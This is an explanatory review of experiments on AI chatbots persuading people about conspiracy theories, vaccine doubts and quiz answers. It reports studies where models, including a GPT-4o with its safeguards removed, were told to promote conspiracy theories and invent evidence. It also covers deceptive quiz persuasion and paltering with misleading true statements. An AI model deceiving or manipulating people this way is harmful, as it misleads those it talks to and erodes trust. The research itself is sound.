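In the version with short replies, the model wrote about half as many words as usual and made about 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26, yet belief fell at least as far. Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, therefore does not seem to determine the result alone. In theory, liars have an advantage because they never run out of claims, but an endless supply of weaker claims helps less if what matters is finding the few facts that answer a person's particular reasons. However, 18 claims is still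 a lot, and the experiment did not test what happens with only three or four.

The researchers also had AI models classify what the chatbot had written. Conversations with more factual rebuttal or more citations of sources and experts tended to produce larger changes. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy had no clear relationship with the result. These are correlations, since the researchers did not set how much of each the chatbot used, but they agree with the experimental comparison. When asked what had persuaded them, participants mostly mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims.

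Deference to AI seems to play only a small part in the effect of these conversations. When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, the effect was about two points larger for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, but people with fairly low trust still moved by almost 11 points. In a separate experiment with nearly 1,000 people, the conversations also worked on participants who thought they were talking to a human, according to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

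### How much the back-and-forth adds

A second experiment, with 903 participants, used the newer model GPT-5.2. Some participants got a single message that responded to the theory and the reasons they had written down, and they could not reply. Their belief in the theory fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 points after a full conversation and 1.4 points after a chat about something unrelated. Among participants who started above 50, 17 percent finished below 50 after the message, 23 percent after the conversation and 1.5 percent after the unrelated chat.

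The single message kept an estimated 79 percent of the effect, though the plausible range runs from 58 percent to slightly over 100 percent. The back-and-forth added about three points, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for political issues. Someone correcting a false belief who needs only one message could reply to a social media post or a search query, without first persuading anyone to chat for eight minutes. A manipulator could do the same if single messages work as well for falsehoods.

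Even the single message was tailored, because the model had read the participant's reasons before writing it. None of the versions gave people a good general fact sheet about their theory, so the experiments cannot separate the value of tailoring from the value of good evidence. This distinction matters for vaccines because good fact sheets about them already exist.

The title *Just the Facts* could also suggest more than the experiments show. Costello and colleagues removed evidence from the conversation but did not replace true evidence with false evidence. Their results therefore show that people respond to what looks like relevant evidence, but not whether that evidence has to be true to persuade them.

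### Antisemitic theories

Conspiracy theories about Jews are centuries old and often tied to prejudice, so they might be harder to correct than theories about the moon landings. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in January 2025 with 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories. The chatbot was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the study also showed that the effect did not depend on OpenAI's models.

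One group discussed their belief with the chatbot and another discussed working from home. A third only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no argument against it. This third group makes the study more informative than most. If people lowered their ratings only because they sensed that the researchers disapproved, the statement should have worked about as well as the conversation. Instead, the conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points compared with the statement, so most of the effect came from something other than learning that the researchers objected to the belief.

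Participants' reasons also varied too much for a standard rebuttal to work well. Sixty percent of the claims made in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, came from only one participant each. A leaflet that answered the most common claims would have missed most of the others.

Rabb and colleagues contacted participants again a little over a month later, and 896 responded. The researchers estimate that 49 percent of the immediate effect remained. Among people who had talked with the corrector, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 after the conversation and had risen to only 70.3 by the follow-up, so about 80 percent of the initial drop remained. The 49 percent estimate is lower because it is measured against the control group, where belief had also fallen by then. People who enter a study with a very high rating tend to give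 a somewhat lower one later, even if no one has argued with them.

On average, the conversation did not change how favorably participants viewed Jews. But among the 266 who started with an unfavorable view, favorability rose by 7.3 points compared with the unrelated chat. The effect on belief was weaker for the people it would be most useful to reach, those who held the most antisemitic conspiracy beliefs at the start.

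### The 2020 election

The belief that fraud decided the 2020 election is partisan, and Republicans hear it from politicians they trust. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments before the 2024 election with a total of 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud. One chatbot tailored its arguments to the information behind a person's claim, and another to the person's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated chat or a simple statement that the claim was wrong did. Their effects did not differ significantly, so appealing to values seems to have added little.

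The strongest deniers changed most, but in the antisemitism study the most committed believers changed least. It is therefore unclear from these two studies whether chatbots are better or worse at correcting committed believers.

*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a study from the University of Maryland's research archive, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Most participants finished with views indistinguishable from their original ones. The chatbot also strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so participants did not all get the same treatment.

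The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because an average can fall substantially even if many people don't change their ratings. In its first experiment, *Just the Facts* analyzed written explanations from 1,058 people who had talked with a chatbot that was free to use evidence, and 474 of them (45 percent) had not lowered their rating. Large changes in some people therefore produced much of the average fall of about 11 points. This may still be a good result for someone trying to correct false beliefs, since a few people dropping a false belief may matter more than many becoming slightly less certain.

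### Theories that are still forming

Most of the theories in these experiments were old, and a model's training text from the internet includes many rebuttals of them. A model has much less material for correcting theories about a new event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested correction soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In the days after the attack on Trump, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman or his motives.

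Short conversations still reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the attacks. An earlier version of the paper covered only the Trump case. It included 789 American adults, and those with conspiratorial views had a five-turn conversation. Some evidence also suggested that the conversations affected how people later judged related events.

This is some evidence against the argument that a corrector must wait for someone to investigate. Before reporters have established what happened, a model can point out that a claim goes beyond what anyone knows, or offer an ordinary explanation for a detail that seems suspicious. But both attacks drew enormous news coverage within hours, and an invented story about a local clinic would not. These experiments do not show that a chatbot could correct a story like that.

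### Correcting a belief without teaching a skill

A corrector would gain a lasting advantage if its conversations taught people to recognize new falsehoods themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this over four weeks. In three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, discussed them with a chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

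The chatbot, which used GPT-4o and a web search, raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average during the conversations. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81 percent of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in 99 percent. The researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so these figures measure the effect of a chatbot that is reliably right.

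The skill did not carry over to unaided judgments, where accuracy on new items was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fabricated items rather than real news. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants had used the chatbot that day, fell by 6.8 points over the month, but this decline was not statistically significant.

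The study does not prove that the chatbot made people worse at spotting fabrications. The final analysis included only 67 of the 105 people recruited, and no group went through the same sessions without the chatbot. Fatigue could explain part of the decline, since the clearest drop came right after people had worked through several conversations. The evidence against a lasting benefit is stronger, because people showed no sign of improvement after a month of successful corrections.

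The drop in belief in other conspiracy theories in the 2024 experiments does not necessarily contradict Rani and colleagues' conclusion, because a person can become more doubtful of conspiracy theories in general without getting better at telling real news from fabricated news. If that conclusion is right, each new falsehood needs its own correction, and the corrector has to reach the same people each time.

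### Vaccine doubts

A chatbot has to meet a higher standard in vaccine trials than in most trials on conspiracy theories. Health agencies want people to get vaccinated, not just to give a lower rating on a scale. They already have leaflets and web pages written by specialists, so a chatbot is useful mainly if it works better than these materials or reaches people they miss. A trial cannot show either by comparing the chatbot with a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

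Researchers tried vaccine chatbots before ChatGPT existed. Altay and colleagues tested one on 701 people in France during the COVID-19 pandemic (*Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines attitudes and intentions*). Users chose from a list of common questions about the vaccines, and the chatbot, which was not a language model, gave answers the researchers had prepared. The comparison group read a brief text about vaccines.

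After a few minutes, chatbot users had more favorable attitudes than the comparison group (a standardized effect of 0.23) and a somewhat stronger intention to get vaccinated (0.12). The result shows that answering people's questions helps. But because the chatbot also provided far more information than the brief text, the experiment cannot show whether choosing questions in a chat works better than reading the same answers on a page.

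A 2025 trial by Sehgal and colleagues made the harder comparison. Its title gives the main result: *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging*. The participants were 930 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and other cancers. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

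- no message;
- official public health material to read;
- about three minutes with a chatbot that gave short, conversational replies;
- about three minutes with a chatbot that wrote in the model's usual style, with longer answers and bullet points.

Compared with no message, the chatbots raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7.1 to 10.3 points on a 100-point scale, close to the effects in some of the conspiracy experiments. But neither chatbot did better than the official material, and the conversational one did significantly worse. Without the group that received the official material, the trial would have looked like another success for AI dialogue. The chatbots' effects had faded at the 15-day follow-up, while the effect of the official material was still present after 45 days.

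These results fit the finding that chatbots persuade mostly by giving people relevant facts. If so, a well-written page can convey those facts as well as a chatbot can, and three minutes of short replies may contain fewer of them. The conversations were also much shorter than in the 2024 conspiracy experiments, and longer ones might have worked better.

A chatbot's advantage over a fact sheet may also depend on how much people's doubts vary. Parents' worries about a vaccine probably overlap a good deal, with side effects and the child's age coming up often, and an agency can answer the common ones on a single page. People gave much more varied reasons for believing antisemitic theories. If so, AI would add most to the defense where people's reasons are unusual or where no institution has written a good rebuttal. Nobody has tested this directly, but a trial could compare a chatbot with an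 equally well-made fact sheet on several topics, some with common doubts and some with rare ones.

The HPV trial also shows why the effect of a chatbot that corrects false beliefs is a poor measure of how AI changes the balance, which depends on how much chatbots add to what each side already had. An agency with good leaflets may gain little per conversation. A group that spreads false claims about vaccines might gain more if its earlier material was crude, or equally little if its videos and posts already worked well. Measuring that gain would require a similar comparison between the group's chatbot and its existing material, which would be hard to do ethically.

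The outcome in both vaccine trials was also a stated intention. Parents who say they are more likely to vaccinate a child still have to make and keep an appointment, and a shift of several points on a scale does not show how many more will.

### What these trials cannot show about a contest

In all of these trials, the corrector has the last word before researchers measure belief. Participants have usually heard the other side before, since they arrive with a false belief and often with reasons for it. But during the conversation only the participant defends that belief, and the participant is usually less prepared than the model. A manipulator's chatbot could answer each correction, or warn people in advance about what the corrector will say.

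The follow-ups come a little closer to testing corrections against opposing persuasion. For two months after the first 2024 experiment, participants could return to the websites and friends that had supported their theory, and their belief on average did not recover. *Just the Facts* also found that, among people who said most of those close to them shared their belief, belief fell by 7.3 points relative to an unrelated chat. So corrections can last in ordinary life, but the researchers did not record what participants read or heard in the meantime, and probably few participants met an opponent who had studied the conversation and set out to undo it.

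The participants were also people who take online surveys for money. They generally did not know beforehand that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out, so the researchers did not select people eager for correction. However, the screening removed anyone who failed attention checks or wrote incoherent answers, and the samples in *Just the Facts* were more educated and less religious than the American public. Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their results might not extend to people active in conspiracy groups, and that few entrenched believers would probably choose to talk to such a chatbot.

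A successful correction does not show how well the same model could mislead. Suppose a chatbot moves people 12 points toward the truth. The whole shift might come from skills that work equally well for a lie, such as answering objections quickly and in detail, so the chatbot would also move people 12 points toward a falsehood. Or eight of the 12 points might depend on having the evidence on its side, so it would move people only four points toward a falsehood. A trial in which every chatbot argues for the truth gives the same result in both cases. Researchers also have to test chatbots that promote conspiracy theories to distinguish the two, as Costello and colleagues did in 2026.

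## Experiments in which the same AI argues for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans, in which a language model argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. They call arguing for a theory "bunking", which this report calls promotion. Within each comparison, both groups talked to the same model about the same kinds of theory, so a difference between their results should come from whether the model argued for or against the theory. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the fourth used several newer models.

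### Why the researchers chose people who were unsure

In most debunking trials, participants already believe the theory, often with ratings above 80. Their ratings have little room to rise, so an experiment on believers would make the model look better at debunking the theory than at promoting it, even if it were equally good at both. Costello and colleagues therefore looked for people near the middle of the scale.

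Each participant described a theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. A separate language model screened the answers and rejected any that expressed firm belief or complete disbelief, though the participant could then try once more. Participants who passed rated a short summary of their theory from 0 to 100, and only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 went on to talk with an AI assistant. The assistant was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and they could send up to ten messages or stop after two.

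Many participants chose familiar subjects, such as the Kennedy assassination, the September 11 attacks, COVID-19, election fraud and the drug industry. Others named theories that hardly anyone else mentioned. Some borderline cases also passed the screening, including paranormal events and sightings of undiscovered animals. The experiments treat the case against each theory as the true side, which is reasonable for most of them. But experts still disagree about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident, so a model that argues against that idea is not clearly correcting a false belief. A few topics like this would make a truth advantage harder to detect, though they could hardly hide a large one.

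Choosing unsure people makes the comparison fair but limits what the results apply to. The experiments cannot show whether a chatbot could persuade someone of a theory they find absurd, or how arguing for a theory compares with arguing against it among committed believers. They do cover the people whom those spreading conspiracy theories and those correcting them would have most reason to try to persuade.

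### How far belief moved in each direction

Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, had retrained to remove most of its safeguards, so it rarely refused requests. Costello and colleagues told the model to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory as persuasively as possible, and allowed it to lie and invent evidence in both cases. Arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 13.7 points, while arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points.

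Study 2 repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offers to developers, and the results were very similar. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers asked it to, so a manipulator would not have needed a modified model.

In Study 3, the researchers added an accuracy instruction, which told the standard model to persuade only with accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the change in belief in each study and the average accuracy of the model's claims on a scale from 0 to 100.

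| Experiment | Promotion: change in belief | Debunking: change in belief | Promotion: accuracy of claims | Debunking: accuracy of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, most safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Study 2, standard model | Similar to Study 1 | Similar to Study 1 | 77 | 89 |
| Study 3, accuracy instruction | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

The accuracy scores come from an automated process. One AI model split each conversation into separate factual claims, and a second looked for sources online and scored every claim.

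Studies 1 and 2 do not prove that promotion is exactly as persuasive as debunking. In Study 3, the margin of error on the difference between them was about three points either way. If Study 1 was about as precise, its results are compatible with anything from promotion being 4.6 points stronger to debunking being 1.4 points stronger. That would rule out a large truth advantage for this model with these instructions, but not a small one.

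Study 1 had no control group, so any general drift in the ratings would make one direction look stronger and the other weaker. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues included a control chat about an unrelated topic, after which belief fell by 1.4 points. With the same drift in Study 1, the real effects would have been about 15.1 points for promotion and 10.7 for debunking, a larger advantage for promotion than the uncorrected results show. The drift in Study 1 was probably smaller, since participants in *Just the Facts* started with much higher ratings, which tend to fall a little on their own.

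### Large changes, and how people felt about the AI

Although the average effects were similar, debunking moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 8 percent for promotion. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of mind, but say this needs more research.

Part of this difference may come from the scale. Participants started at about 55 on average, slightly above the middle, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points. If the starting ratings followed a bell curve with the 11-point standard deviation found in one of the experiments, about a third of people were above 60, while only about 9 percent were below 40 and so too low to fall by 40 points. Among people with enough room to move that far, the rates would be roughly 12 percent for promotion and 18 percent for debunking, which still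 favors debunking, but by less than two to one.

The balance also varied with how readily people believed in conspiracies in general, which participants reported in a 15-item questionnaire before the conversation. In each of the first three studies, debunking was weaker relative to promotion among people with higher scores. A manipulator may therefore have an advantage among the people most inclined to seek out conspiracy theories, even if the two sides are evenly matched on average. Political ideology made a difference only in Study 1, so that result may have been due to chance.

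Participants liked the AI better when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. They thought its arguments were stronger, felt they had learned more new information, and found it more collaborative and less adversarial. They did not see it as noticeably more biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after those in which the AI argued for the theory. Participants gave all these ratings before the researchers told them that the AI might have misled them.

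Two ordinary explanations for this are possible, but the experiments tested neither. Many people already know the official account of a famous event, so arguments for a hidden plot are more likely to be new to them. A model that takes someone's suspicions seriously is also more pleasant to talk to than one that explains why they are mistaken.

Liking the AI did not make promotion more effective than debunking within a single conversation. It could matter more outside an experiment, where people choose which chatbots to return to. If users return more often to a chatbot that encourages their suspicions, a manipulator could make up for weaker persuasion with greater reach. But participants had only one conversation with their assigned model, and the researchers did not measure whether they wanted another.

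Talking about one theory had a small effect on belief in others. Scores on the general questionnaire rose slightly after promotion and fell slightly after debunking.

### Correcting the beliefs the AI had created

Everyone in the promotion group received a correction before leaving. They first read a notice that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and answered questions to show they had understood. They then had a second conversation with an AI, which had the full transcript of the first and the instructions behind it. The researchers told this AI to identify the false claims the participant had heard and rebut them in detail in its first message. Participants then rated their theory a third time.

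After the correction, people who had just become more convinced of a theory believed it less, on average, than they had at the start of the study. In Study 1, the same model, with its safeguards removed, both misled and corrected participants.

This is encouraging for correctors, but few will work in such favorable conditions. The correction came within minutes. The researchers, who had an authority that a rival chatbot would lack, told participants plainly that something was wrong with what they had heard. The correcting model also had the exact claims it needed to answer, which a corrector outside the laboratory usually would not have, and the promoting model could not reply.

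Research on debriefing, the explanation participants receive at the end of a study, gives some idea how much these conditions matter. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, tested the brief notices that universities normally require. Misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with unrelated content. Among people who read a standard notice before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Standard notices worked more consistently for harmless myths, such as the belief that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

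When Clayton and colleagues gave the notice earlier, it helped Democrats but had no clear effect in the full sample. A third version combined an early notice with a detailed fact-check and a box that people had to tick to affirm that they had seen false information. In two experiments, this version made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard notice had no discernible effect.

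Costello and colleagues' correction had much the same elements. It was immediate and specific, and participants had to show they understood that they had heard falsehoods. But Clayton and colleagues got their result with written text and no chatbot, so it is unclear how much the second AI conversation contributed. Costello and colleagues could have tested this by giving some people only the notice and a written rebuttal, but everyone in the promotion group went through the full procedure.

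How long the correction lasted is also unknown, because participants gave their final rating straight after it. *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) provides some reassuring evidence. It followed up 1,547 people, recruited through an Irish news website, who had read invented stories about COVID-19 and then received a detailed explanation of what was false. A week later, they were less likely to believe the stories or to remember the events as real, and the small effects on their health plans had disappeared. Some of this improvement could be ordinary forgetting, because the study had no uncorrected group for comparison. Greene and Murphy did not want anyone to leave with false information during the pandemic.

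Other studies have found that corrections wear off. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) notes that people quickly forget corrective messages. In two experiments with 6,983 people, *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* found that the effects of fact-checks largely faded within two weeks, although reminders made them last longer. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, belief in corrected headlines rose again after a delay but stayed below belief in uncorrected headlines. The most durable corrections labeled both the false detail and the true one, which is close to what the correcting AI had to do.

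These studies used headlines and short articles, which are much weaker than several minutes of argument about a person's own suspicions. A false belief that someone acquired in a long conversation might outlast its correction, or it might fade just as quickly. Nobody has tracked both the belief and the correction over time after a conversation with an AI.

The experiments also tested only one order. They found that a correction undid the effect of earlier arguments for a conspiracy theory, but did not test whether arguments for a theory could undo the effect of an earlier correction.

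### What the accuracy instruction changed

Study 3 used the standard GPT-4o again and still instructed it to persuade people in the assigned direction, but now without lying or inventing evidence. The added instructions included the words "you MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments", which applied even when the model was arguing for a theory about something that had not happened. The researchers used the same wording for promotion and debunking.

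The instruction barely changed the effect of debunking, which lowered belief by 11.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 9.0 to 13.5). Promotion raised belief by only 4.8 points (2.8 to 6.9), about a third of its effect in Study 1. Claims on both sides became more accurate, and the gap between them almost closed. The promoting model's claims averaged 90 for accuracy with the instruction, up from 77 in Study 2. The model could therefore identify and leave out many of its own false claims, so those it made in the earlier studies were at least partly due to its instructions and not a lack of knowledge.

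Promotion became weaker for two reasons, and the first was that the model did not always carry it out. Costello and colleagues used another AI to judge whether the model's first reply tried to persuade the person in the assigned direction. It did in 99 percent of debunking conversations but only 85 percent of promotion conversations. They then read 60 of the promotion conversations that failed this test. Often the model began by arguing for the theory, brought in accurate information, and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average in the promotion conversations that failed the test.

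The second reason was that the model was less convincing even when it did argue for the theory. A rough calculation shows how much each reason contributed. If *x* is the average rise in the 85.4 percent of conversations where the model complied, then

0.854*x* + 0.146 × (−14.4) = 4.8

which gives *x* ≈ 8 points. Weaker arguments therefore account for the drop from 13.7 points in Study 1 to about 8, and the failed attempts account for the rest of the drop, from 8 to 4.8. The calculation ignores small differences between the groups and between the two versions of GPT-4o, but it suggests that weaker arguments mattered somewhat more than refusals.

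Comparing only the conversations in which the model agreed to promote a theory with all the debunking ones would be misleading, because the model may have refused to promote the theories with the least evidence behind them, which are also the easiest to debunk. The researchers therefore had the model answer the opening of each conversation under the opposite instructions as well, so that they could limit the comparison to theories it would argue both for and against. Promotion was still 3.2 points weaker than debunking (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 6.1).

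This is a modest truth advantage, and the interval almost reaches zero. It also helps answer a question that theory left open, whether invented evidence can make up for a weaker case. The true side did better by about three points in Study 3, where neither side was supposed to invent anything, but the advantage disappeared in Studies 1 and 2, where both sides could. Inventing evidence seems to have added several points to the promoter's effect and almost nothing to the debunker's, which was about the same in all three studies.

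Someone using AI to correct false beliefs can therefore adopt the accuracy instruction and lose almost no persuasiveness. A manipulator who writes their own instructions has a strong reason to leave it out, so the instruction protects the public only where a developer or platform imposes it.

### Misleading people with true statements

The accuracy instruction did not reduce promotion to zero, because the model could still palter. It could leave out context or put two true statements side by side so that they seemed to imply a false one. *When intents to educate can misinform* gives several reasons someone might prefer paltering to lying: a statement that is close to the truth can be more persuasive, listeners are less likely to notice the deception, and a palterer who is caught can deny having lied.

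For example, a model could truthfully tell someone that a US House committee concluded in 1979 that a conspiracy was probably behind the Kennedy assassination. It could leave out that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording, and that a National Academy of Sciences panel rejected this evidence three years later. A fact-checker who examined only the model's statement would have to mark it true. To catch the deception, they would need to know what the listener was likely to conclude and which missing fact would have changed that conclusion.

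The automated accuracy scores have the same weakness, because they rate one claim at a time. The almost equal scores for promotion and debunking in Study 3 meant that the individual claims were about equally accurate, but not that the two conversations gave people an equally accurate picture.

Most of the promoting model's claims were true even when it was allowed to lie. In Study 1, about 20 percent of its claims scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 10 percent of the debunking model's claims. The quarter of promotion conversations with the highest average accuracy raised belief by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. In Study 1, these conversations were about as persuasive as the average promotion conversation.

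Accurate conversations promoted conspiracy theories well, yet instructing the model to be accurate made it much less persuasive when promoting them. One possible explanation is that some theories have more suspicious facts surrounding them than others. Accuracy varied by topic, and where there was plenty of real material, the model may have had both less need to invent claims and an easier case to make. If so, the instruction would have weakened promotion mostly on topics where such material was scarce.

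A high average accuracy score can also include an important lie. Suppose a model makes 15 claims, of which 14 score 95 and one, an invented confession by a government official, scores 5. The conversation's average is 89, but the confession may be what persuades the listener. A third possibility is that the instruction changed how the model argued as well as what it claimed, for example by making it admit more uncertainty. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations, so they do not show how much of the promoting model's success depended on false claims.

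Paltering is harder to defend against than fabrication. Someone can check whether a study exists, and a model can often avoid inventing one when told to, but judging whether a set of facts is misleading requires knowing the rest of the evidence. A correcting chatbot may be better suited to countering paltering than a fact-checker who labels individual claims, because it can supply the missing context in conversation. In Study 3, the correction again substantially reduced belief among people who had talked to the promoting model, although under the same favorable conditions as before.

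### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Study 4 tested several newer models with their standard safeguards in place. The instructions again allowed lying. Costello and colleagues found no consistent truth advantage across these models, which suggests that the results of the first two studies were not specific to GPT-4o.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was an exception, because it refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. The same model had argued effectively against people's theories in *Just the Facts*. For this model, the balance clearly favors correction over promotion, but the advantage comes from its refusals rather than from people's greater resistance to falsehood. Nothing suggests that it would promote theories poorly if it complied.

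GPT-5.2 was also among the more powerful models of its time, so its refusals show that a more capable model is not necessarily more useful to manipulators. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, had complied with the same kind of request. The difference presumably comes from how OpenAI trained them, so a later version could behave differently again.

A model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories stops only the manipulators who depend on that model. Other models in Study 4 refused less, and Study 1 showed that someone who can retrain a model may be able to remove most of its reluctance. But someone arguing against conspiracy theories can use almost any model. Refusals therefore make promoting conspiracy theories less convenient, and how much that helps depends on how easily a manipulator can switch to another model.

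### What people were willing to post

The researchers did find one large difference between truth and falsehood, which was in what people would share. After their conversations, participants wrote mock social media posts. Debunking had a large positive effect on these posts, while promotion had little effect. A model could therefore make someone more inclined to believe a theory without making them much more inclined to spread it.

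This could matter a good deal for the balance, because people who post about a conversation can spread its effect to others who never had one. Suppose a corrector and a manipulator each talk to 1,000 people and shift private belief equally far. If the corrector leads 100 people to post something more accurate than they otherwise would have, and the manipulator leads only 20 to post something less accurate, the corrector has five times as much influence on everyone else. These numbers are invented, but they show how the truth could have an advantage in public even when both sides change private belief equally.

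Reputation is one possible explanation. A person can privately suspect that a government is hiding something and still not want friends and colleagues to see them say so, whereas posting doubts about a conspiracy theory is less likely to embarrass them. The participants were also unsure to begin with, and a rise from 55 to 69 leaves most people short of certainty. A shift of that size may change someone's survey answer without leading them to argue for the theory in public.

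Mock posts only approximate real ones. Participants' friends were not going to read them, and participants wrote them because the study asked them to, whereas most people who change their minds never post about it. Writing for researchers may also have made participants more careful than they would be in a private group where everyone shares the same suspicions. In such a group, correcting a conspiracy theory could be riskier to a person's reputation than spreading it.

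## Experiments on questions with known answers

In the conspiracy experiments, the true side was almost always the one that denied a plot. If the AI had argued better for one side, that might have been because of the kind of story it told rather than whether the story was true. Political questions are even less suitable, because many of them have no true side. Quiz questions avoid both problems because each has a right answer, and researchers can randomly choose for each question whether a persuader argues for or against that answer. The same participant can then hear the same persuader tell the truth about one subject and lie about another.

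The disadvantage of these questions is that people care little about the answers. Someone who changes their mind about the longest river in South America doesn't risk losing friends over it, so these experiments may make persuasion look easier than it is on subjects that matter to people.

### A quiz with money at stake

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans for a study using a ten-question quiz. Some took the quiz alone. Others discussed each question in a live chat with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

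Everyone earned £5, and the most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders earned another £10. The bonus gave quiz takers a reason to be careful, which participants in most persuasion experiments lack, and gave human persuaders a reason to try hard.

Some questions tested general knowledge. Others paired a real answer with an invented one. For example, one asked whether the Incas or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" had no written language. A third set asked for forecasts two weeks ahead, for example of the temperature in New York. Persuaders knew the right answers except on the forecasts, where they saw only the recent trend.

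A follow-up with 559 people tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. The follow-up had its own group of people who took the quiz alone, but no human persuaders. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly.

| Persuader | Quiz taken alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
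|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2 points) | 55.1% (−15.1 points) |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8 points) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3 points) | 57.8% (−17.5 points) |

Every question had two options, so a person guessing at random would get half the questions right. People whom Claude misled did only slightly better.

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether arguing for right or wrong answers. On the questions used in both studies, DeepSeek was more persuasive than the first study's human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on one of its open models, describes a similar test with 100 participants, in which the model was significantly worse than humans at persuading people of wrong answers.

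Claude's chats had 70 words per question, compared with 14 in the humans' chats. Claude also used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of these words had more success. The researchers looked for this pattern afterwards and did not vary the wording themselves, so the pattern may reflect something else about how Claude writes.

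### Whether falsehood was more persuasive

Both AI models lowered accuracy more than they raised it, but the truth was more persuasive than lies when measured as a share of the possible change. People who took the first quiz alone got 70 percent right, so a truthful persuader could add at most 30 points, while a deceptive one could take away 70. Claude achieved about 41 percent of the possible gain (12.2 out of 29.8 points) and 22 percent of the possible loss (15.1 out of 70.2). DeepSeek achieved 34 percent of the possible gain and 23 percent of the possible loss.

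Neither measure is fully fair, because someone who is certain of an answer is hard to persuade no matter how much room the scale leaves for change. Schoenegger and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 12 questions that more than 90 percent of solo quiz takers had answered correctly. Claude's truthful persuasion then raised accuracy by 15.3 points and its deceptive persuasion lowered it by 10.9, so truthful persuasion now had the larger effect.

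The same figures show roughly what happened on the easy questions. They made up 12 of the 54, so if *x* is the loss on them, then

(42/54) × 10.9 + (12/54) × *x* = 15.1

which gives *x* ≈ 30 points. Claude seems to have talked many people out of answers that almost everyone gets right alone.

The study's main tests compared AI with humans rather than truth with falsehood. Its results are consistent with a modest advantage for either truth or falsehood, depending on which questions are included and how one adjusts for the room people had to change their answers.

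### How the AI's influence faded

On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human persuader, but this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. DeepSeek's lead started at about seven points and shrank by 0.8 points per question. The human persuaders' success stayed the same.

Most of the decline came when the AI argued for wrong answers. In those cases, Claude's success fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the tenth. When it argued for the right answer, its success fell by less than half a point per question, which was not statistically significant. DeepSeek showed the same pattern. People did not learn the right answers until the end of the quiz, so they must have been reacting to something in the conversations.

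Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people lost trust in Claude after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. They counted cases where someone remained at least 80 percent confident of the right answer after Claude had argued for the wrong one. People followed Claude 72.6 percent of the time before such a case and 60.5 percent after. Some of this drop could arise because people who resist once tend to resist again. But that should also have lowered the success of human persuaders, which hardly changed (60.0 percent before and 59.1 percent after).

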